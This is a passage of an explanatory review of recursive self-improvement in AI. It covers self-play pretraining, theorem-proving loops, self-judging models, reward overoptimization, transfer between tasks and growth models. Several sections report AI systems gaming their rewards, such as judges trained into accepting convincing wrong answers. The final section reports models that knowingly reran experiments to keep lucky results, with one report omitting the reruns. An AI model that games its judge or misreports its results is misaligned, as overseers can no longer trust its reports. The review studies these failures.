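Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed even the pretraining on human text. They started with two small networks with random weights. The *generator* writes computer programs, and the *learner* tries to predict each program's output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, images and sound as sequences of bytes.

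The programs run on a *universal machine*, a simple computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Its language has eight basic instructions, such as "add one to this number" and "repeat this part", plus ten abbreviations for common combinations. Every sequence of instructions runs without an error, so even a generator that picks instructions at random produces usable programs.

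Difficulty would be a bad reward here, because a program can print random bytes, which are as hard to predict as anything can be and teach the learner nothing. Cowsik and colleagues reward *learning progress* instead:

r = |g · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

Here g is the learner's gradient on the program's output, which indicates how each weight affects the prediction error. θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_past is its weights halfway through the training so far. P rescales each weight according to how large a step the training method would take with it. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results.

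Suppose the learner has only two weights, and training has raised the first by 0.2 since the halfway point and left the second unchanged. Then θ_past − θ_now is (−0.2, 0). If we ignore P, an output with a gradient of (−0.5, 0.1) earns 0.1, because the learner could predict it better by continuing in the same direction. An output with a gradient of (0, −0.9) earns nothing, although it would change the learner more. Outputs the learner has already mastered earn almost nothing, because their gradients are close to zero. Random bytes should also earn little, because they pull the weights in directions that don't match the learner's past progress.

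The researchers then tested the learner on material that neither network had trained on, including web text, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA and program code. As they increased the computing used for self-play, the prediction error on each fell along a power law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the error, C is the amount of computing, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the error above E. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099.

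A version that drew its programs at random from the same language improved much more slowly, so most of the benefit came from learning which programs to write. By round 512, the generator had found programs that print Fibonacci and geometric sequences, while the researchers found none in 164 million random programs. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) had already shown that a model can gain something from random computation without a learned generator.

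The researchers also tested whether the generator's programs became better training data over time. They trained new networks from scratch on programs sampled from the generator's history up to various points, using the same amount of data each time. The later the point, the better the new networks predicted text, audio and images. This showed that the self-made data helped a new learner, and nobody made that comparison cleanly for AlphaGo Zero.

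The prediction errors are still high. Guessing among 256 equally likely bytes gives an error of 8 bits per byte. On web text, four self-play networks with 1 million weights each, averaged together, reached 5.34 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 40 equally likely bytes. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports errors of 3.82 to 3.95 per token for standard models with 140 to 664 million weights, trained on web text from the same collection. Tokens are fragments of text, and *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) reports that they average 4.56 bytes in that collection. If that average also applies to the standard models' tokens, those models reach about 1.2 bits per byte, equivalent to guessing among two or three bytes.

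Those models are more than a hundred times larger, and Cowsik and colleagues' own larger networks improved on 5.34. Some of the gap would remain at any size, though, because self-play can teach general patterns such as copying, counting and nesting, but not English spelling or the capital of France. The researchers accept this and don't propose self-play as a replacement for natural data. They also used it to train a network with 24.4 million weights before ordinary training. On photographs, the network then needed 421 million tokens of training instead of 588 million, not counting the self-play, but its final advantage was small.

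The method made limited use of natural data. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring the error on web text and DNA, though they never trained on either. They also chose the reward after trying several alternatives, and took the ten abbreviations from common patterns in programs people write.

### When the number of proved theorems grows exponentially

Experiments can show only how far a loop has run. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask under what conditions it would never stall. They picture all theorems as points in a network, with lines between theorems of similar difficulty. In each round, the conjecturer steps from known theorems to neighbouring ones, the solver proves what it can, and a new solver trains on the results. Their proof rests on five assumptions:

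1. *A starting supply.* The system begins with some theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. *Reliable training.* After training on enough proved theorems of some kind, the solver can prove all but a small share ε of that kind with a success rate of at least p.
3. *Similar neighbours.* A solver's success rates on two neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. *Access to neighbours.* The conjecturer can find the neighbours of any theorem.
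5. *Many ways out.* The network is infinite, and every finite group of theorems has many lines leading out of it. More precisely, if one counts the lines at each theorem in the group and adds up the counts, at least 1/κ of the total belongs to lines that leave the group, for some fixed number κ.

The second and third assumptions let the system keep finding new proofs to train on. If p is 0.5, a solver that has mastered a theorem proves each of its neighbours at least a quarter of the time. Sixteen attempts at a neighbour will all fail at most about 1 percent of the time, so the system can nearly always find a proof and add it to the next round's training.

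Chen and Li prove that if ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems that the solver can prove after t rounds is, with high probability, at least

K · [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

where K depends on the starting theorems. (The probability falls slightly with each round, but more careful training can keep it high for any given number of rounds.)

In an infinite network without loops, where every theorem has four neighbours, adding up the links of each theorem in any finite group shows that at least half lead outside the group. κ is therefore 2, and 1/(2κ²) is 0.125. If training misses 5 percent of theorems, the guaranteed number grows by a factor of (0.95 / 0.875)² ≈ 1.18 per round and doubles about every four rounds. If training misses 12.5 percent or more, the theorem does not guarantee any growth.

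The fifth assumption fails if the theorems form a single line, because a group of neighbouring theorems then has only two links to theorems outside it, however large the group is. A system that has mastered the group can add at most one theorem at each end per round. Nobody has measured whether real mathematics is closer to a line or to the structure the assumption requires, or whether a language model can reliably find neighbours in the required sense.

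The second assumption is also demanding, because it requires the same kind of model to learn each round's theorems equally well from the same number of examples, however hard the theorems have become. In the worst case, each round also loses a share ε of the chains of theorems that lead to new ones, so each training example takes more starting theorems to produce. With ε at 5 percent, an example in round 50 would take about 13 times as many starting theorems as at first. That increase is small compared with the guaranteed growth of more than 3,700 times over the same period.

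A more basic limitation is that the theorem counts proofs regardless of their value. Chen and Li point out that a solver could learn to prove exponentially many theorems that are all just increasingly complicated arithmetic. Bailey and colleagues saw something close to this when the conjecturer without a guide produced many more provable problems but fewer useful ones. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few steps of something the solver can prove, and a conjecturer designed to increase it. This measure is much higher for a solver whose theorems are spread across mathematics than for one that can prove just as many theorems in a narrow area.

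### How long the loop can run

The Lean experiment is the best evidence so far in language models for the third premise, that the loop can keep going without new human data. Its solver was still improving after about 200 rounds, while R-Zero declined after three at most. The only human problems the Lean solver used were the ones it was meant to solve.

The system may still have been heading for a stall. With a ceiling of 67.1 percent, it would never solve about a third of the problems. Some of these may be unprovable because of translation errors the filters missed. The formula also has a built-in ceiling, so fitting it can't show that progress would continue without limit. But nothing in the results suggests the system would eventually solve the whole set.

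These experiments don't show whether such a ceiling would be below the skill level that AI research requires. They used models with at most 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading companies' models. Bailey and colleagues expect a larger conjecturer to write better problems but haven't tested this. A larger conjecturer might also find subtler ways to get rewarded for useless problems.

With a sound verifier, the hardest part of keeping the loop going seems to be choosing what to practise. Lean can check whether a proof is right, but not whether the theorem was worth proving, and the fixed guide that judged this relied on hand-tuned instructions. Bailey and colleagues think a fixed guide will probably not be enough for the hardest problems, because different steps become helpful as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on the solver's history, so that it learns to favour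 the kinds of invented problem that were soon followed by a solution to the original problem.

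## Tasks that no program can check

The loops that have run longest depend on a verifier, such as Lean or the rules of Go. The fourth premise of the argument requires the loop to extend to tasks that have no verifier, such as choosing research questions, giving advice or running a company.

### How much feedback a task gives

Tasks differ in how soon and how reliably anyone can find out whether the work was good:

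| Feedback | Example | What a training loop would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Instant and exact | Making a sorting program faster | Thousands of test results and timings per hour |
| Slow and costly | Developing a drug that prevents heart attacks | One trial result after several years |
| A matter of judgement | Choosing which of two research questions deserves a year's work | Opinions, which often differ |

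Many jobs mix all of these. Someone developing a new training method for language models can time a piece of code in seconds, but may wait weeks to learn whether the method works on a large model. Before doing either, she has to judge which of many possible methods is worth trying.

Even reliable feedback holds a loop back if it is slow. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study of fusion reactor plasma, which can take more than 120 million CPU-hours, or about 500 days on 10,000 processor cores. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that recursive self-improvement can go no faster than the slowest physical test needed to confirm an improvement. But this limits only the improvements that need a physical test. A system could make many changes to its own training software and check each one on a computer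 within hours.

When no program can check the output, developers can use a trained model as the judge, train the system on checkable tasks and hope that the skills carry over, or let it act in the real world and measure what happens.

### Models that judge their own work

A learned judge can score work that no fixed rule can score. *Writing-Zero* (2025), for example, trains a judge to compare pieces of creative writing, then uses its judgments to train writing models.

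In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, answer instructions and score its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had scored higher. They argued that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback, which people can't give. Over three rounds, the model became better at both following instructions and judging answers, so each round could supply better feedback than the last.

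The improvement in judging may not last. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the method by having the model judge its own judgements and train on those as well. The table shows how often each version's judge agreed with people:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, with a control on answer length | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

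Both judges performed best in the second round. If the writer keeps training after the judge has stopped improving, it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on school mathematics, with the known right answers hidden from the judge. A small Qwen model answered without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers and trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with everything else the same, accuracy rose slightly and the judge did not become more lenient.

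The wrong answers had also become more convincing to other models. A Llama judge accepted 57 percent of them, up from 48 percent, and a Gemma judge accepted 92 percent, up from 76 percent. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to accept an answer, 55 percent of the wrong answers passed.

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

gap = (1 − a) · f − a · m

where a is the share of answers that are correct, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, so a model that is right 20 percent of the time leaves room for a gap of 80 points. When the model could write out its reasoning and got 84 percent of a similar set of problems right, the gap after training was only 9 points. Self-judging is therefore riskiest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong, which are also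 the tasks where it most needs to improve.

Zhou found that the judge accepted only 1.2 percent of the wrong answers if it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, compared with 71.9 percent if it was simply told to recompute the answer. But committing first works only when a question has one right answer that the judge can find. Two good scientists asked to name the best research question in their field would probably name different ones, and the difference would not show that either was wrong.

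Developers can instead check a judge against human opinion, but results from a small sample can mislead them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with people on 80 percent of a small sample. The same judge agreed with people on 51.9 percent of the full set.

### How far a learned score can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a system optimises harder against an imperfect judge. The judge was a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human opinions would have cost too much, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the large one would score higher, then optimised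 a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores.

One way to optimise is to write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The researchers found that the true reward then follows

R = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, a measure of how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. For this method, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. α measures how useful the score is at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the results are:

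| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The first ten answers bring most of the gain. Beyond about 1,400, adding more answers makes the result worse, because the search increasingly finds answers that the judge overrates. This decline is called *overoptimization*. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, R = d · (α − β · log d).

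Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one, which is mildly reassuring for a loop whose policy keeps getting stronger.

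*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall even in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the gain is at most

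σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much the answers vary in true quality, K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given question. Once the comparisons are the limiting factor, doubling this maximum requires quadrupling the logarithm, so 2pM would have to rise from 1,000 to about a trillion, for example.

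The model assumes that a judge learns nothing about other answers from comparing two, whereas a real judge generalises. Even so, the predicted shape closely fitted experiments in which small reward models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons made by a model with 70 billion weights. If that shape also holds for human preferences, a fixed stock of them can support only limited improvement, and collecting more soon adds very little. A loop could avoid this limit if its judge improved without new human preferences, as J-Zero's judge apparently did for ten rounds. Otherwise, the loop needs feedback that contains more information than a preference between two answers.

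### Two cycles of Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

Lee and colleagues, who work at the Japanese company Sakana AI and the University of California, Berkeley, tried the self-judging loop on open-ended research in October 2026. Their method, Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, organises copies of one model into a team. The model was Qwen3.6-27B, and the training tasks were research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy that GPT-5.5 had written. Each cycle has three steps:

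1. For each project, the model writes a plan that assigns roles to copies of itself and specifies what each must report back. The team carries out the plan, the model compares the result with the best one so far, and it revises the plan.
2. The team carries out the best plan 18 times. The model ranks the results and keeps the work behind the top 15 for training.
3. The model trains on that work with the plan removed from the instructions, so that it learns to work this way without being told.

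Teamwork among copies of the model takes the place of search here. Outside graders preferred the team's work to a single copy's in 85 percent of comparisons, though the team also wrote about 2.4 times as much text. The model keeps most of the 18 results, so teamwork probably improves the training data more than ranking does.

The main reported result is that after two cycles the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per fragment of text it wrote on four public research tests. The scores themselves changed as follows:

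| Test | Graded by | Before | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench (machine learning papers, out of 10) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (research reports, out of 1) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programs) | A program | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench (predictions from data) | A program | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | A program | 37.5% | 35.2% |
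| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | A program | 62.6% | 61.1% |

On DSBench, the score rose by only 2 percent, so nearly all of the gain per fragment came from writing less. The two largest gains were on tests graded by language models, and the model made those gains by finishing more often. On MLR-Bench, it delivered 50 papers in 60 attempts, up from 31, but the average score of a delivered paper fell from 3.07 to 2.88. AstaBench showed the same pattern. The extra papers may have been on harder tasks, so this doesn't prove that quality fell, but nothing suggests that it rose. The MLR-Bench gain is statistically significant when the comparison uses the averages of the five repeated runs (p = 0.005), but not when it uses the 12 separate tasks (p = 0.23).

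On three research projects kept out of training, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the new model's work above the original's in 53.9 percent of judgements after one cycle and 69.9 percent after two. The model never trained on these judgements, so they are better evidence than its own. But the judges are also language models, and Zhou's results show that other models can accept one model's convincing mistakes as correct.

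The model trained only on doing the projects, but it also became better at planning and judging them, two of the jobs that produce the next version. When the original model carried out plans written by the once-trained model, the results beat those from the original model's own plans in 64 percent of comparisons. After two cycles, the model's verdicts agreed with the outside graders' 93 percent of the time, up from 73 percent.

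Two cycles can show that such a loop doesn't fail at once, but not whether it would keep improving. Other loops also improved at first, but R-Zero's models got worse after three rounds at most, and the judges in the meta-rewarding experiment peaked in the second round. *ReSAIL* (2026) describes a similar collapse in agents that repeatedly train on their own behaviour, and tests a remedy for three cycles.

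### Whether practice on checkable tasks carries over

Developers would need learned judges much less if practice on mathematics and code also improved judgement in other areas. Gwern considered this far transfer essential, but studies from 2025 disagree about how common it is. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved in other areas.

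Huan and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-weight model on mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its average on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, from 45.7 to 53.2 percent. Imitating a larger model's correct solutions instead lowered it to 21.1 percent. Many versions of the loop also train by imitation, but they imitate the model's own solutions, which should change its habits less than copying another model's.

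Other studies found that the benefit depends on how similar the tasks are. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that gains can vanish in areas that require different patterns of reasoning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other areas improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, while improvement on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mostly required training on those same tasks. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), mathematics training barely helped with code or science, and it made larger models worse at a logic puzzle.

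In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts in each run, always with the same learning algorithm, and varied only the choice of prompts and the source of the reward. Another language model graded the conversation tests.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
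|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, with a verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training a model on mathematics also made it better at code. It improved conversation too, but much less than training on conversation did. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still did only about as well in conversation as the one trained on mathematics.

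The last row is more surprising, because training on conversation improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. A reward model can therefore be useful well outside the tasks it was meant for, at least over a short training run.

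The starting model had learned only to predict text, so some of these gains may come from learning to answer questions at all. A model that already does this well would have less to gain. Conversation is only a rough stand-in for the judgement that research requires, and none of these studies tested whether a model had become better at choosing research questions. They do not show that enough skill carries over, but they show that some does, which makes the fourth premise more plausible.

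### Learning from what happens in the world

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think AI systems should learn mainly by acting and observing the results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. A system trained on such ratings can't discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They want *grounded* rewards, which come from the consequences themselves. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could be a report of how the cake tasted from someone who ate it, rather than an expert's guess from reading the recipe.

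Other signals could include a patient's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users choose the goal through a neural network that turns a request such as "improve my fitness" into a combination of signals and adjusts that combination when the user is dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

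This would help where experts are wrong, but such a network is a learned judge, and a system that optimises hard against it could exploit its errors. The signals have the same weakness, since a tutor rewarded for exam results may teach the exam and neglect the language.

Slow results are another difficulty. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *thoughts on sutton* that a language model rewarded only for final outcomes learns very little from each attempt, even though an attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long. People who spend a year running a business learn far more than whether it made a profit, because they notice how customers, suppliers and colleagues react. Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems learn in a similar way, using a model of the world that predicts the effects of their actions and keeps learning from everything they observe. MuZero learned such a model for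 games, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind never progressed from simulations to open-ended real problems.

Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed investment so far, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the idea works.

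### Sutton and Javed's objection to synthetic data

Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their reason is the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Any approximation therefore leaves things out, and a system has to keep correcting its approximation through experience.

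According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…*, Sutton also thinks that nobody can make synthetic data for other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world covers only a microscopic part of it. Someone also has to decide which data to generate, which brings human judgement back into a process meant to do without it.

The objection is strong for tasks such as advising a patient or running a company. If real customers would hate a new product for a reason that a language model has never come across, practice conversations with imaginary customers will not reveal it.

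The best reply, which The Next Web also makes, is that a program can check answers in mathematics and code. A proof that AlphaProof finds in Lean is a real proof, so it doesn't matter that the world is larger than Lean. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as an early success of learning from experience, but they reject a fixed procedure for generating data, which a stronger system would soon outgrow. A conjecturer partly answers this objection, and also the worry about human judgement, because it decides what to generate and changes as the solver improves.

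AI research falls between these cases. A system can test a new method by training a small model, and the result can differ from what the system predicted. By running such experiments in a loop, the system could learn which methods work on small models. It would learn much more slowly which of them still work on the largest models, because each test at that size is expensive. Experiments of either size don't directly measure whether the question was worth asking.

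## Whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster

Even if AI systems acquire the skills of a good researcher, the fifth premise holds only if their research speeds up by more than each new improvement gets harder to make.

### A simple growth model

Let S be the capability of AI systems. Assume that AI does all the research, so that the research effort in each month is proportional to S. Assume also that the total effort needed to reach a capability of S, counted from the very beginning, is proportional to

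S^(1/r)

Here r, the "returns to research effort", is the number of times capability doubles when total effort doubles. Doubling total effort makes systems four times as capable if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as capable if r is 0.5.

Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the doubling before it. But the systems doing the work are now twice as capable, so they supply effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

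2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

| r | Each doubling takes | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | just as long | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real system can do that, so the model must stop being accurate before then. When r is 0.5, capability rises by the same amount every month, so each month's gain is a smaller fraction of what the systems can already do.

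*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also uses r and describes progress as fading over time when r is below 1. It concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, which implies an r above 1, but warns that the evidence is limited data and simplified models.

The growth model is simplified too. It treats r as a constant, although returns could fall sharply as systems approach the limits of their design. It also treats capability as a single number that can double, but a system may become much better at programming and hardly any better at choosing experiments. As long as people still do part of the research, doubling S less than doubles the total effort.

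### When computing is scarce

The most disputed assumption is that research needs only researchers. It also needs computing power to test new training methods, and improving an AI system doesn't by itself increase the number of chips available.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

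labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. Suppose research effort in the growth model follows this formula, and the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling S then multiplies effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. The table compares this with the original model and with a case in which capability adds nothing to research effort:

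| r | Effort rises in proportion to capability | Labour rises, computing stays fixed | Effort stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.73 | 4.00 |

With a fixed amount of computing, progress speeds up only if r is above about 1.8, and even at an r of 2 it speeds up only slightly.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on whether computing power is a bottleneck as mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they do.

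The same paper cites a study by Tom Davidson and colleagues that considers hardware along with software. They find that if AI automates research on both fast enough, an intelligence explosion is possible in principle, even with bottlenecks in automation. The explosion would take longer to start because new chip designs have to go through factories. The paper also mentions a possible workaround of continuing to improve the same model after its initial training. Training a model on its own checked solutions is one way to do this.

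### Why self-play slows down

AlphaGo Zero belongs in the last column of the table. Its network takes the same time to evaluate a position however well it plays, so a fixed set of chips runs about as many simulations on the third day as on the first. Getting better at Go doesn't add computing power or improve the learning algorithm, so in the growth model each doubling takes longer than the one before, whatever the value of r.

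Experiments with the board game Hex show that this slowdown is regular. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), AlphaZero learned Hex on boards of several sizes, and the computation it needed could be calculated from the board size and the desired level of play. Its Elo rating rose with the logarithm of the training computation, at the same rate on every board size, according to the summary in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

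Each equal gain in rating requires multiplying the total computation by the same factor. Suppose a program that uses the same computing power every day gains 200 points between the end of the first day and the end of the second. It will gain the next 200 points by the end of the fourth day and another 200 by the end of the eighth. Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as a power of the computation. The growth model predicts a curve of the same shape when effort stays fixed.

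Performance rose smoothly as computation increased, without the sudden jump Jones had wondered about. This may be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

The Hex experiments also showed that a program with less training can play as well as one with more if it searches longer before each move, and that the trade-off between training and search computation follows a simple relationship. Jones was surprised that search could so easily replace training, since a search takes far less computation. This is probably because a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

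Self-play does not accelerate just because an improved network needs less search to produce moves of a given quality. The same chips could generate more examples of that quality, but the network has already learned to play at that level. To improve further, it needs better examples, which require more search, and this uses up the computation saved.

The size of the network also limits improvement. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both improved very little over a long stretch at the end of training. Once a network nears the best play it can learn at its size, more training adds little. In the paper's experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, another board game, the best use of a fixed amount of computing was to train a larger network and stop long before its improvement levelled off. If the same rule holds for Go, chess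 and shogi, DeepMind could have produced stronger programs in the same training time by using networks up to 100 times as large. Go is a much bigger game than Connect Four, so the rule may not carry over.

A program that has reached its plateau can't improve further by playing more games. Someone has to give it a larger network, more chips or a better algorithm. Training language models on newly invented problems delays the plateau but has not removed it so far.

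### How to tell whether the improver got better

A rising test score is not enough to show that a loop improves its own methods. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined how often researchers provide evidence beyond test scores. They searched for papers whose title or abstract used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 173 they found, 114 reported experiments with a working loop, and 90 of those described the loop as recursive self-improvement.

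They separate five claims that such a paper might make:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the first one | Independent scoring on tasks that played no part in development |
| Accumulation | Performance rises from round to round | The same kind of test after every round |
| Repeatability | The loop works again when restarted | At least two full reruns, each with such a test |
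| Better improver | A later method of improvement produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test |
| Compounding | The improver's gains grow over time | Repeated swap tests with growing gains, and the total cost |

A loop with a fixed improver can satisfy the first three, but the fifth premise needs compounding.

A *swap test* gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the systems they produce. Suppose a loop raises a model's score from 40 to 50 in its first round and from 50 to 65 in its second. The improver may have got better, or the model that scored 50 may have been easier to improve. The swap test gives both improvers a fresh copy of the model that scored 40. If the old improver raises it to 50 and the new one to 54, the new one is better by four points from that starting point. If both reach 50, the test gives no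 evidence that a better improver caused the larger gain in the second round.

Chen and colleagues prove that a run in which the system and its improver always change together can't show whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster, even if the run is repeated. Gains can shrink as a system nears the top score on a test even though its improver is getting better, so neither a speed-up nor a slowdown in such a run establishes whether the fifth premise is true.

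Chance can also make a loop appear to improve when it hasn't. If a loop tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that raises the score on a noisy test, it will accept about four of them on average. The score will seem to rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, but a fresh test would show no gain on average. The same bias makes a search overestimate the value of its best-looking move.

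Of the 90 papers, 60 percent tested the final system on tasks not used to choose it, and only 22 percent ran and tested the whole loop at least twice. Twenty-six claimed a better method of improvement. Twenty-three of these reported some kind of comparison, usually in favour of the new method, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver with the same starting point and budget.

An AI assistant did the first round of classification for the census and made a fair number of mistakes. A human coder also classified a sample of the papers, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of the 177 cases where the two disagreed. The shares in that sample were lower still, at 45 and 14 percent. The count of four is more reliable because an independent coder checked every paper that claimed a better improver.

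These papers leave the distinctive claim of recursive self-improvement, that each round makes the next one faster, mostly untested. A few rounds of rising scores can't establish that kind of compounding. The missing tests don't show that the improvers failed to improve, and most of the papers are very new, with 106 of the 173 appearing after the end of August 2026.

Cowsik and colleagues ran a test on their program generator that comes close to a swap test. The generator became a better source of training data, but extra computing still brought shrinking gains, so improving the generator did not make progress accelerate.

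### Asking models to invent a training method

A more direct test is to ask a model to improve the training methods themselves. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published early results from one such test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a method for improving a language model after pretraining. They had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results without internet access.

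The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The models' task was therefore to invent a better way for models to learn from their own work, which makes this an unusually close test of whether the data loop can improve itself.

Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of that gain, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding the parts that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even this seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

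Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, the selection effect that Chen and colleagues describe. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's report did not mention its reruns. A laboratory that let such a model choose its own next training method without checking each result would risk adopting changes that do nothing.

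Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of the original result, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when given the text of the paper.

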